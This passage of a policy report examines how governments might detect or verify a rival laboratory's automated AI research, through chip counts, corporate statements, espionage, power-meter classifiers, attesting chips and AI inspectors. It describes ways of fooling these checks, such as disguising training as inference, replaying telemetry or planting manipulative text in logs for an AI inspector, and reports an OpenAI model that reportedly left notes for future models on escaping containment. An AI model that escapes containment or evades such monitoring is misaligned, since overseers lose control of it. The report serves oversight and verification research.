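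California's and New York's AI laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish argues that regulators should also consider a model's abilities and how much AI is speeding up research.

The disclosure also worried people who want international agreements based on monitoring large clusters of chips. The writer backslashN fears that clusters too small to be monitored could soon be dangerous, and another commenter concludes that covert projects are easier than advocates of such agreements had assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that a model as capable as the first Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the latest efficiency gains.

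### Chips in other countries

National chip counts miss the compute that companies rent abroad. Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them, so a count of the chips in China understates the compute those laboratories can use. A count of the chips in the host country does not show who is renting them.

The United States has tried to restrict this practice. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Licence applications should give American officials a record of some rentals. If the rule also leads Chinese laboratories to return to domestic chips, sites such as Horinger will account for more of their compute. But some laboratories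 might use smaller rentals or intermediaries instead, and American analysts would then know less than before.

Chinese analysts watching American companies can locate the large American data centres that hold much of the relevant compute, but they have to work out which company is using each one, and tenants can change within weeks.

### Monitoring compute without consent

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of finding out where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they are using it (Fist and colleagues, recommendation 12 of 23). It suggested using intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared imagery, and intelligence on the chip supply chain.

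The main purpose of this monitoring is to support future agreements. If two countries agreed to limit automated research and inspect each other's declared data centres, each would still worry that the other had undeclared ones. Fist and colleagues also expect governments might need an agreement before inspection technology is ready, in which case intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking. They compare this with how American agencies track fissile material to support international nuclear inspectors.

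The proposal looks more promising for finding compute than for learning what it is used for. Infrared images can reveal a site's heat, and so roughly how much power it uses. Supply-chain records can help analysts notice when a country has bought more chips than its known data centres hold. Neither would show whether the chips are running an AI researcher or a customer's chatbot, so agencies would have to learn that from intercepted messages and informants. The nuclear comparison is also weaker here. An undeclared stock of weapons-grade uranium is alarming in itself because the material has few civilian uses, but a large stock of AI chips has many ordinary explanations.

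### Compute as a ceiling

Chip counts are more useful for ruling laboratories out than for showing that one has automated its research. A laboratory that automates its research needs chips to run the AI researchers, carry out their experiments and train each new generation of models. Few organisations have enough to do all this near the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably more than a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The AI laboratories at Google and Meta were probably the only others on a similar scale.

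Tadepalli borrows a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute has an exponent of 0.45. In this model, a laboratory with the same labour as a rival but a tenth of its research compute would progress at about 35% of the rival's pace. Full automation would widen the gap, because the labour would also run on chips. With equally good models and a tenth of the chips, the smaller laboratory would have a tenth of both inputs and progress at a tenth of the pace. It could still run a recursion, but it would be unlikely to overtake a larger laboratory that was also running one.

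Supply limits can also help analysts estimate a country's maximum domestic production of AI chips. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. An American analyst could therefore badly misjudge the amount of smuggling and still be fairly confident that Huawei's output was far below Nvidia's.

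The ceiling excludes fewer laboratories as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling about sixfold a year, the rate Epoch has estimated, a run that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now, and Horinger's present chips could finish it in six days. The leading companies would benefit from the same efficiency gains, so a small laboratory would not necessarily catch up with them. But it might be able to start its own recursion, which would give a government more places to watch. For now, an intelligence agency can concentrate on a handful of companies.

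## What statements, staff changes and spying can show

A government can use chip counts to work out which laboratories are able to run a recursion. To learn whether a laboratory is actually running one, it needs evidence from people, such as an executive's announcement, a legally required report, or a message copied by a spy. This evidence can bear much more directly on the decisions that define full automation, but its sources may be mistaken, lying, or trying to raise money.

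### What companies announce

American companies are open about wanting to automate AI research. Fist and colleagues collected several statements from the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years away from building its next generation autonomously. Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, said in May that all the leading laboratories were quite focused on self-improving AI. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June newsletter article, OpenAI wrote that it saw early signs of recursive self-improvement in existing systems.

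Chinese companies began to talk this way in 2026. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of the phone maker Xiaomi's AI model, told policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*).

Zhipu, a Beijing company that also uses the name Z.ai, has made some of the most explicit statements. In July its founder, Tang Jie, sent staff a letter setting out a two-year plan, and the press obtained it within a day. 可 (2026), in *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布*, lists the plan's four aims, including "fully self-training" AI. Models would produce new training data by competing against each other. They could also restructure their own code inside a secure test environment, so that human engineers no longer limited the pace of improvement.

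In September Tang described a first result. 吕 (2026), in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*, reports that agents running on the company's GLM-5.3 model did most of the work of moving a related model onto Chinese-made chips, and in two weeks roughly tripled the amount of work the chips could handle. Tang said that full recursive self-improvement was still far off, but that a loop in which the model improves the system that serves it had started to run.

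Tang's account is detailed enough to place on the scale from assistance to full automation. According to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), people still set the goals, built the tests the agents used to find out what had gone wrong, and reviewed every high-risk change. That makes it directed automation, in a branch of engineering where results are easy to check. Outsiders can inspect one of the agents' corrections, which went into a public software library.

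Tencent used the same vocabulary for something narrower. 凤凰网's *腾讯发布科学发现智能体Hyra-1.0* (2026) reports that in July the company introduced a research agent, Hyra, which it described as capable of recursive self-improvement. Hyra proposes solutions, tests them and builds on its earlier attempts. It beat the public records on three AI engineering tasks. One was to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, which took 76.4 seconds. People had chosen how to measure success on each task, so this was also directed automation.

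### Five levels of self-improvement

Also in September, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a paper called "The Last AI Built by Humans". The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises its five levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed |
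| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | Decides what to learn next |
| 4 | Decides how to adapt after release |
| 5 | Redesigns the process of improvement itself |

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels and put 5.9% of them, or about 29, at Level 5. Under the paper's definition, people can still set objectives, control access to resources and veto releases at Level 5, so the count doesn't show that 29 laboratories have started a recursion. A Chinese company could therefore truthfully announce a Level 5 system while people still directed its research, and an American analyst who took "Level 5" to mean full automation would raise a false alarm.

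Such work may also have an ordinary motive. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that the researchers see self-improvement as a possible answer to the rising cost of developing models. A state worried that a rival is seeking dominance would interpret the same research very differently. The paper gives only its authors' views, though, and The Rundown AI cautions that China's wider tolerance for the risks remains unclear.

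### How much the talk proves

Zhipu was raising money when it made most of these statements. Yicai Global's *Z.AI's Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion From Private Placement* reports that by mid-September the company had spent all the money from its January IPO and nearly 35% of a larger sum it raised in July. Its shares had fallen 76% from their June peak. A company in that position has a strong reason to describe ambitious goals, whether or not it is close to reaching them.

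News reports can exaggerate such a goal further. According to Yicai Global, Zhipu told the stock exchange that about 60% of the new money would pay for next-generation models, self-training, large-scale training runs, computing resources and the systems that serve its customers. 凤凰网's report on Tang's post described the same 60% as going solely toward recursive self-improvement. The filing gives no separate figure for automating research, but an analyst who relied on the news report would conclude that Zhipu was putting about $3 billion into it.

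A filing is still better evidence than a social media post, because a listed company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. But the company can protect itself by using broad categories, as Zhipu did, so a filing may also be less specific than a post.

A company's statements deserve more weight when they go against its interests. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's safety policy places fully automated AI research at its "Critical" threshold, at which the company would halt further development until it had defined suitable safeguards. One sign of reaching the threshold is that generational improvements keep taking a fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024. OpenAI would gain little by falsely announcing that it had reached the threshold, but it would have a reason to interpret the threshold narrowly and announce late.

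Even sincere claims of self-improvement often rest on the wrong kind of evidence. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies whose authors described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Most showed that the final system was better than the first. That is weaker than showing that the system had become better at making improvements, which could contribute to an intelligence explosion.

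To test whether a system has become better at improving models, researchers can give an earlier and a later version of it the same model to work on and the same budget, then compare the results. In an audit of 90 published studies, only four of the 26 that claimed this kind of progress made that comparison. Only 22% of the 90 checked the results of two or more runs of the whole process, so a lucky run could explain the gain in many of the others. A company may have better evidence that it hasn't published, but a government could reasonably ask for this comparison before treating a rival's announcement as a warning.

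Dismissing all such talk as marketing would also be a mistake. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that leading American companies talk about danger to justify huge fundraising rounds and safety rules that only they can afford. This is probably partly true, but a warning can be commercially useful and still be correct. Chinese officials who accept the commentary's view might ignore a sincere announcement from Anthropic, just as American officials might ignore one from Zhipu.

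### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, is the main American law on internal deployment. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule.

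These summaries need not reveal that a company has automated its AI research. The law defines catastrophic risk by its possible results, such as mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage from a cyberattack or from a model that escapes control. A company that had fully automated its research but judged those results unlikely could report a low risk without disclosing the automation. Kaplan also suggests that a frontier developer may never need a training run above the law's threshold, in which case some developers might avoid these duties altogether.

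New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act were both pending in December 2026. Incident reports are poorly suited to detecting a recursion, because one that goes smoothly is not an incident. Fist and colleagues recommend a federal law more closely aimed at the problem, which would require companies to be open about how they manage the risks of automated research. It would also cover incident reports and protect whistleblowers.

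A foreign government can read the frameworks published under these laws, but California exempts the confidential summaries from public-records requests. The foreign government might try to steal the summaries, and the state emergency office that holds them may be an easier target than an AI company.

China has no obvious equivalent. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of certain public services to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover the internal use that matters here. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) presents one commentator's proposal, which has no official standing and would go much further. Laboratories would keep tamper-proof research logs, report anomalies promptly and give outside bodies real access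 to their models. Systems that did most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits, and the proposal would ban unsupervised development of fully self-improving AI.

### Hiring and departures

Staff changes are easy to follow because researchers announce new jobs and companies advertise vacancies. A laboratory that no longer needed people to do research might stop hiring junior researchers and then let existing ones go.

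Hiring can be evidence that people still matter to a company's AI research. 郑 (2026) reports in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯* that Tencent hired two former OpenAI researchers within about seven months. One of them, Yao Shunyu, joined in December 2025 and changed how the company developed its models. He discarded training data that he considered useless and shifted attention from public rankings to users' experience. If hiring one person changes the direction of a company's research, people are probably still choosing that direction. But this evidence goes out of date quickly. AI's share of Anthropic's research rose so fast in 2026 that what an employee knew in February could have been badly wrong by the autumn.

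Departures are harder to interpret. Many technology companies have laid off staff for ordinary reasons to keep only their best people, and a company that had automated its research could give the same explanation. It could also avoid layoffs by moving researchers to other teams, such as customer products, while a small group and its AI systems continued the main research, so the number of employees would look the same from outside.

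### Flerov and the missing papers

The best-known inference from silence in the scientific literature comes from the Second World War. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942 Flerov went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

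Flerov concluded that the research had become secret because the United States was working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. He was right about the secrecy, as American physicists had been withholding fission papers since 1940. His letter came before the first controlled chain reaction, in December 1942, and the first bomb test, in July 1945. Before he wrote, Soviet spies in Britain had sent Moscow reports on bomb research.

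His inference worked because fission researchers had published freely until the war, and there were few other explanations for so many of them falling silent at once. AI companies already keep much of their best research private for commercial reasons, so their silence is weaker evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a laboratory has started a recursion, and that 90% of laboratories that start one would stop publishing. Silence raises the estimate to about 49% if only 5% of other laboratories would fall silent, but only to about 7% if 60% of the others are already silent.

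Silence from a Chinese laboratory might be more informative than silence from an American one, at least among companies that publish as much as Zhipu and Tencent. Zhipu published a quite detailed technical account of its agents' work, and Tencent released Hyra's results. If either company suddenly stopped publishing, American analysts would have reason to look more closely, although a government order to protect commercial secrets could also explain the silence.

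A modern laboratory could also avoid the silence that Flerov noticed by having its AI systems write a steady supply of sound but unimportant papers and publishing them under its researchers' names. An analyst counting papers would see no change, but one who read them might notice that the best people no longer seemed to be working on the hardest problems, which is closer to what Flerov did.

### What an insider or a stolen message could settle

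A record of who makes the decisions would be the most valuable thing a spy could obtain. A laboratory's permission list would help, and its internal messages could show whether people still make the decisions reserved for them. For example, a research director might write that she has not rejected any of the AI's proposals since the spring, or ask a colleague why the AI started a large training run. Satellite images and benchmark scores could not show this. Stolen messages can also reveal plans, so they are one of the few sources that might give warning before a recursion starts.

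A determined spy may be able to get such material. In 2026 an engineer at a leading American AI company was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and pleaded not guilty. A security start-up reported that its AI agents had entered another leading company's business systems and reached internal messages. The company confirmed a limited intrusion but said the agents had not reached its models or source code.

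Even a well-placed informant can misjudge a laboratory. An engineer sees her own team's work but may know little about how executives choose research directions. METR found that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the company's evidence, so an honest employee might report recursive self-improvement that a colleague would deny. Several informants on different teams would be better than one, but harder to recruit.

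Fist and colleagues recommend that American intelligence agencies improve their collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI development, and counter threats to American AI companies. Analysis may matter as much as collection. An intercepted message about "fully self-training" could refer to a laboratory that runs itself or to a project for generating data, and a translator without technical knowledge could easily choose the wrong meaning. Fist and colleagues also want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to have a budget of at least $84 million a year and to advise senior officials directly, which could help agencies interpret what they collect.

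### Whether AI workers would keep the secret

Large secret projects are vulnerable because many people know about them. Some people who worry about a secret intelligence explosion argue that automation would remove this weakness, because a few senior scientists could direct thousands of AI workers and far fewer people would need to know.

The AI workers would also be under much stricter control than any human staff. They cannot go home or meet a journalist, and their employer can read everything they write, question them without limit and erase their memories. A government could impose similar conditions on human scientists only at great expense, and doing so would probably make them less productive. The company could also use AI to monitor its remaining employees' computers for signs of a leak, and to give each employee only the information needed for a particular task.

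One objection is that the project would still need an enormous amount of compute, and foreign intelligence agencies would probably be watching any company that had it. Another is that the company would need money, which is easier to raise with an impressive product. Its best models might also need contact with customers to improve. Defenders of the argument reply that a company could sell weaker models to the public, or give a few rich clients such as trading firms limited access to better ones. They add that seeing a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing.

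AI workers may also reveal more than the argument assumes. Fist and colleagues cite security incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 as evidence that companies already struggle to monitor and control new models. They mention an OpenAI model that reportedly left notes for future models on how to escape the company's containment. An agent that broke into another organisation's computers would draw attention to the laboratory that ran it, and a laboratory with thousands of agents would have many more chances for that to happen.

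The complete record that makes AI workers easy to supervise can also be stolen. Human researchers settle many things in conversation, which leaves no record to steal. A laboratory that stored its agents' instructions, reasoning and results would have a nearly full account of its automation, and a spy who copied it would not need an informant. The laboratory could delete the records, but it would then struggle to find out why an experiment had failed or whether an agent had misbehaved. An AI workforce seems likely to reduce leaks by employees but make a successful intrusion more damaging.

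### Whether anyone would believe a whistleblower

California's SB 53 protects employees of American companies who are responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not protect them if they tell a journalist, so a whistleblower who used only the protected channels would alert American officials but not a rival government.

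An employee who went public might not be believed. Executives have said for years that their AI is about to transform research, and an employee's post saying that the intelligence explosion had begun would sound much the same. Documents would be more persuasive. Logs of AI systems choosing and running their own research would be good evidence, as would a body of internal correspondence too large to invent easily. A company could make even a genuine leak less credible by arranging false ones beforehand, so that the public had already seen several similar claims prove false.

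### Hiding a recursion and pretending to have one

A laboratory that wanted to hide that it had automated its AI research could do most of the hiding by acting as it had before. It could keep its staff, sell its previous generation of models and describe its progress in accurate but uninformative terms, as Anthropic did when it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled its pace of research. Its government might help by classifying the work.

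A company might also claim more automation than it had, to attract investors or to persuade competitors that they had already lost. A government might encourage the claim to strengthen its negotiating position. Under MAIM such a bluff would be reckless, because it could provoke sabotage aimed at a project that did not exist. But the company's executives may be thinking about their next funding round rather than the risk of a foreign attack. A third country, or a group that wanted to start a conflict, could also forge documents suggesting that a laboratory had started a recursion.

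Exaggeration is easier to expose than concealment. If a company claims that AI has made its research ten times faster, outsiders can expect much better models within months, and the claim loses credibility if none appear. A company that falsely denies having automated its research can keep releasing ordinary models indefinitely, and nothing in its public record would contradict the denial. A rival would need a source inside the company to catch the lie, and would have to consider whether the company had discovered the source and was supplying false information.

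## What inspections and monitoring by agreement could show

A laboratory that has not automated its research may want to convince a rival of this. Its word alone would not be enough, so it could let the rival check. This checking by consent, called verification, can give the rival access to a data centre's wiring, chips and logs, and to the people who work there.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce limits on AI research, from rewards for whistleblowers to software that monitors employees' computers. Some are old and simple. For example, Scher suggests placing auditors inside AI companies, just as American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Other proposals rely on newer technology, partly to learn more and partly to avoid giving foreign inspectors unrestricted access to the building.

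### Power meters

A meter on a chip's power supply can show what kind of work the chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

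Training is recognisable because it has more phases than inference, which only runs the model forward. Each training step also works backward to calculate how the model should change, and then updates it. During the update, the chip probably spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so its power use briefly dips.

A company could try to disguise training as inference. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, such as slowing the chip down or mixing in decoy inference. They trained a classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the hardest one, which combined decoys with updates to only a small part of the model, between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a training run would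 take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

Chips also report their own power use and temperature, so an inspector could use those readings instead of a separate probe. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on more than 1,400 records of these readings. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, it averaged 98.2% accuracy across 20 kinds of evasion but only 42.6% against the hardest. The chip's owner also controls the software that reports the readings and could replay those from an innocent job, which is a more basic weakness. A separate probe avoids this problem, but an inspector has to install it, protect it from tampering and probably stay on site.

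These are laboratory results from one chip running models far smaller than the frontier ones. In a real data centre, each chip would also produce 17,280 five-second windows of readings a day. If the classifier mistook 0.1% of inference windows for training, a cluster of 50,000 chips would generate about 860,000 false alarms a day. An inspector would therefore have to look for chips that set off the alarm repeatedly. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses recordings in which training episodes are hidden within work declared as serving customers.

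A meter still could not distinguish an AI researcher's inference from a customer's. It could detect AI researchers' experiments on a cluster that the company had declared did no training. But the company could run them elsewhere, and many are small. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the new algorithms in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

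### Chips that attest to what they run

A chip could instead keep a record that its owner cannot alter. A secure component would take a digital fingerprint of the model and the program, count the operations, and sign the result with a secret key the manufacturer built in. An inspector could check the signature without seeing the model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how such chips could confirm how much compute and data a training run used and how many parameters the model had.

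A signed record would show which model ran and for how long, but not who requested the work, so it could not by itself distinguish automated research from ordinary inference. Use of an unreleased model would at least suggest internal work. Signatures would be more useful for protecting other evidence. If the chip also fingerprinted every request and answer, the company could keep its logs private but could not rewrite them before an inspection.

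A company might defeat the system by extracting the secret key, tampering with the chip, or doing the sensitive work on chips without the secure component. A government would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Chinese inspectors might doubt a signature from an Nvidia chip, and American inspectors might doubt one from a Huawei chip.

Monitoring technology is not ready for use between rivals. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current chips offer few readings an outsider can trust, and that a capable adversary can modify them. As a stopgap, it tests giving a chip small tasks and timing its responses. Delays can show that the chip is busy, but not what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that overseeing all of a model's inference may require new chips, or existing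 ones refitted with a secure processor and a tamper-proof case.

### Re-running a sample of computations

An inspector can test a company's records by repeating some of the work. The company hands over a model, a request and the answer it says the model gave, and the inspector runs the same request on a trusted machine to see whether the answer matches. For training, the company saves copies of the model at intervals, and the inspector repeats the training between two copies to see whether the first leads to the second. Yonadav Shavit proposed such a scheme for training in 2023.

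The sample can be small. If a company has falsified 1% of its records and the inspector re-runs *n* of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99^*n*, so about 300 re-runs give a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the cluster handled a million requests that day or a billion.

The easiest way to defeat this check is to leave work out of the records, since the inspector can't sample a computation the company never declared. The inspector therefore also has to ask whether the declared work accounts for the chips' time. If the declared requests would keep a cluster 70% busy and meters show it 95% busy, the company needs to explain the gap. Small rounding differences between machines also leave some room for cheating, because the inspector has to accept answers that nearly match.

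Re-running a recorded computation establishes that the record is genuine. An accurate record of an AI doing research would pass this check, so someone would still have to read it to see that it was research. Re-running the computation requires no new invention, but producing complete and trustworthy records does. No government is known to have tried the method on a rival's laboratory.

### AI inspectors that report only a verdict

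Companies would most want to avoid letting inspectors read their records, because the records contain their best ideas and their customers' private data. Scher suggests having an AI screen a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and pass on only findings about compliance, so the human inspectors would learn that a program broke the rules without learning how it worked.

Arms control specialists have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads, whose designs are secret. They developed detectors that measure a warhead behind an "information barrier" and show only a green or red light. Allowing only yes-or-no answers would also limit what a dishonest AI inspector could steal. One answer a day amounts to at most 365 bits a year, or fewer than 50 characters of text, provided the inspector has no other way to send information out.

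An AI inspector is the only one of these technical methods that addresses automation directly, because it could read an agent's instructions and see whether a person had chosen the experiment. Claude compiled Anthropic's index of its own automation from the company's internal records, which shows that an AI can do this kind of reading. But the inspector would need a precise question to reach a verdict. Whether a laboratory has fully automated its research depends on definitions that even people with complete access dispute. It is easier to determine whether an AI started a training run above a certain size without a named person's approval, although a laboratory would pass that test even if a manager approved everything unread.

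The host could defeat the inspector by withholding logs or by planting text in them that manipulates the AI. Scher also worries that an AI might sabotage the verification, and that outside inspectors would struggle to confirm that the right review took place every time. Both governments would have to trust the same model. They might build it together from published code and run it on a machine that both had examined, but each would still have to rule out a hidden flaw that the other knew about.

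Companies already use commercial AI tools to review code for bugs and security holes, and Scher thinks developers could adapt some of them. It is much harder to use such a tool on behalf of a hostile government when the company being inspected is trying to fool it, and so far this has only been proposed.

### Customers or AI researchers

Suppose a company declares that a cluster of 50,000 chips serves customers. The inspector's meters show steady inference and almost no training. This is consistent with the declaration, but also with the cluster running thousands of AI systems that do research and run their experiments elsewhere, so the inspector asks for more records to tell which it is.

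| Record | If the cluster serves customers | If it runs AI researchers | How the company might fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of requests | Many outside accounts | The company's own systems | Send internal requests through outside accounts |
| Payments | Roughly match the paid use | Missing, or from affiliates | Pay itself through shell companies |
| Model in use | One on public sale | Perhaps an unreleased one | Do the research with the public model |
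| Content of sessions | A wide mix of tasks | Training code, experiments and their results | Leave the revealing sessions out |
| Jobs that agents start | Few on the company's own chips | Many on the company's own chips | Pass the orders through an intermediary |

The inspector could start by comparing the number of tokens the cluster produces with the number its users account for. Suppose it produces 100 billion tokens a day, of which paying customers account for 70 billion and free users for 20 billion. The remaining 10 billion might be attributed to testing and waste, but they could also be the output of nearly 1,200 AI researchers, each writing 100 tokens a second, or about 8.6 million a day.

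Billing records can narrow down which clusters might be running automated AI research, but they can't show for certain which ones are. They can also mislead, because a cluster that serves a paying customer may still be running AI researchers if that customer is an AI company using the model for research.

An inspector could tell from the content of the sessions whether the work is AI research. If a random sample of the unexplained sessions showed agents designing experiments, launching them on the company's chips and using the results to plan more, the inspector could be confident that it is. The inspector would also need the record of who set the agents' goals and approved their larger experiments to conclude that the research was fully automated, and would want to question those people. Signed fingerprints and re-runs could establish that the logs were complete and genuine, and an AI inspector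 could read the logs so that no foreign official had to.

Scher and Thiergart say that verifying a claim about every use of a model would be difficult and would probably require tight security throughout the model's development, so that no copy could run unobserved.

### Sites that nobody declared

Finding no automated research at one site proves little if the work has moved to another. Inspectors can make such a move harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using cameras to show that nobody removes chips from a declared data centre, and checking building plans for hidden rooms, a practice borrowed from nuclear inspectors.

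Finding an entirely secret site depends mostly on intelligence work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes, from a single analysis of public information, that outsiders can detect facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It adds that more effort might reveal smaller ones. If each copy of an AI researcher needs five chips, a site just under that size could run about 2,000 copies.

An agreement could let inspectors visit suspicious sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member state to demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher points out that no state has ever used this power. A similar right for AI might deter some cheating even if no state used it, but governments have little experience of how such a confrontation would go.

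### A threat that needs the access it is meant to win

Inspections need a host that agrees to them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them.

Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state cannot obtain inspections by threatening to punish a recursion that it needs those inspections to detect.

He considers one solution, in which a state threatens things it can already see, such as the rival's ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival accepts inspections. He says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. Anything the rival disclosed under such pressure would also need very close scrutiny, because the rival would have a strong incentive to show as little as possible.

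Defenders of MAIM can reply that the threat need not depend on good information. If a state might sabotage a large project on suspicion alone, innocent laboratories have a reason to prove their innocence. Suppose a laboratory thinks a mistaken attack has probability *q* and would cost it *D*, and an inspection would remove the suspicion but expose secrets worth *E*. It should accept the inspection if *qD* is greater than *E*. With a 10% chance of an attack that does $50 billion of damage, it should accept if the secrets are worth less than $5 billion.

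The danger of being attacked by mistake can give a laboratory a reason to accept inspections, but that reason is strongest when the threatening state is reckless and weakest when it is careful. The laboratory must also believe that a clean inspection will end the threat. If the rival might attack anyway, the laboratory would have revealed its secrets without becoming safer. A laboratory that really has automated its AI research would refuse inspections or show inspectors a different building.

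### Proof of compliance and exposure to attack

The cost *E* is central to a broader explanation of why rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides could save money by keeping the same balance with fewer weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman conclude that the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state. If proof requires more openness than the state can safely allow, no agreement is possible even when both sides want one. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War.

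Verifying that people still run a laboratory looks difficult because the logs that prove it could help a rival catch up, as could the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. MAIM adds a physical danger, because a building plan that helps an inspector count chips would also help a saboteur disable them.

Some of the proposals would let the inspected side prove just as much while revealing less. An AI inspector could read the logs and report only its verdict, which reveals far less than the logs themselves. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can look closely at the AI work without seeing anything else. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, so inspection might become more acceptable in one respect as AI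 takes over the research.

The verification methods that expose the least information are currently also the least developed. If the United States and China wanted verification within a year, they would have to rely on resident auditors, interviews and people reading logs, which expose the most. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may stop an agreement before technical limits do, and it leaves open how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

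### From "Pacing the Frontier" to Shenzhen

The AI company employees who appealed to the US government in July were partly asking for this technology. In their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", they asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives.

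Fist and colleagues read three claims into it: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to pace the work is a good response. They find some evidence for the first and think the others rest more on argument than on data. They also consider "pacing" vague and propose a conditional version, in which the government would define in advance which automated research activities were too risky. A company that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. Somebody would have to check whether a company had crossed it.

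To make that possible, they recommend a consortium of government and industry that would provide hardware for testing verification methods, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. These were still recommendations in August 2026, which suggests that the technology was at an early stage.

Talks between the two governments have moved faster than the technology but have not covered inspections. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two sides set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.

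On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. This would help with public models, but a laboratory can automate its AI research with models that it never releases.

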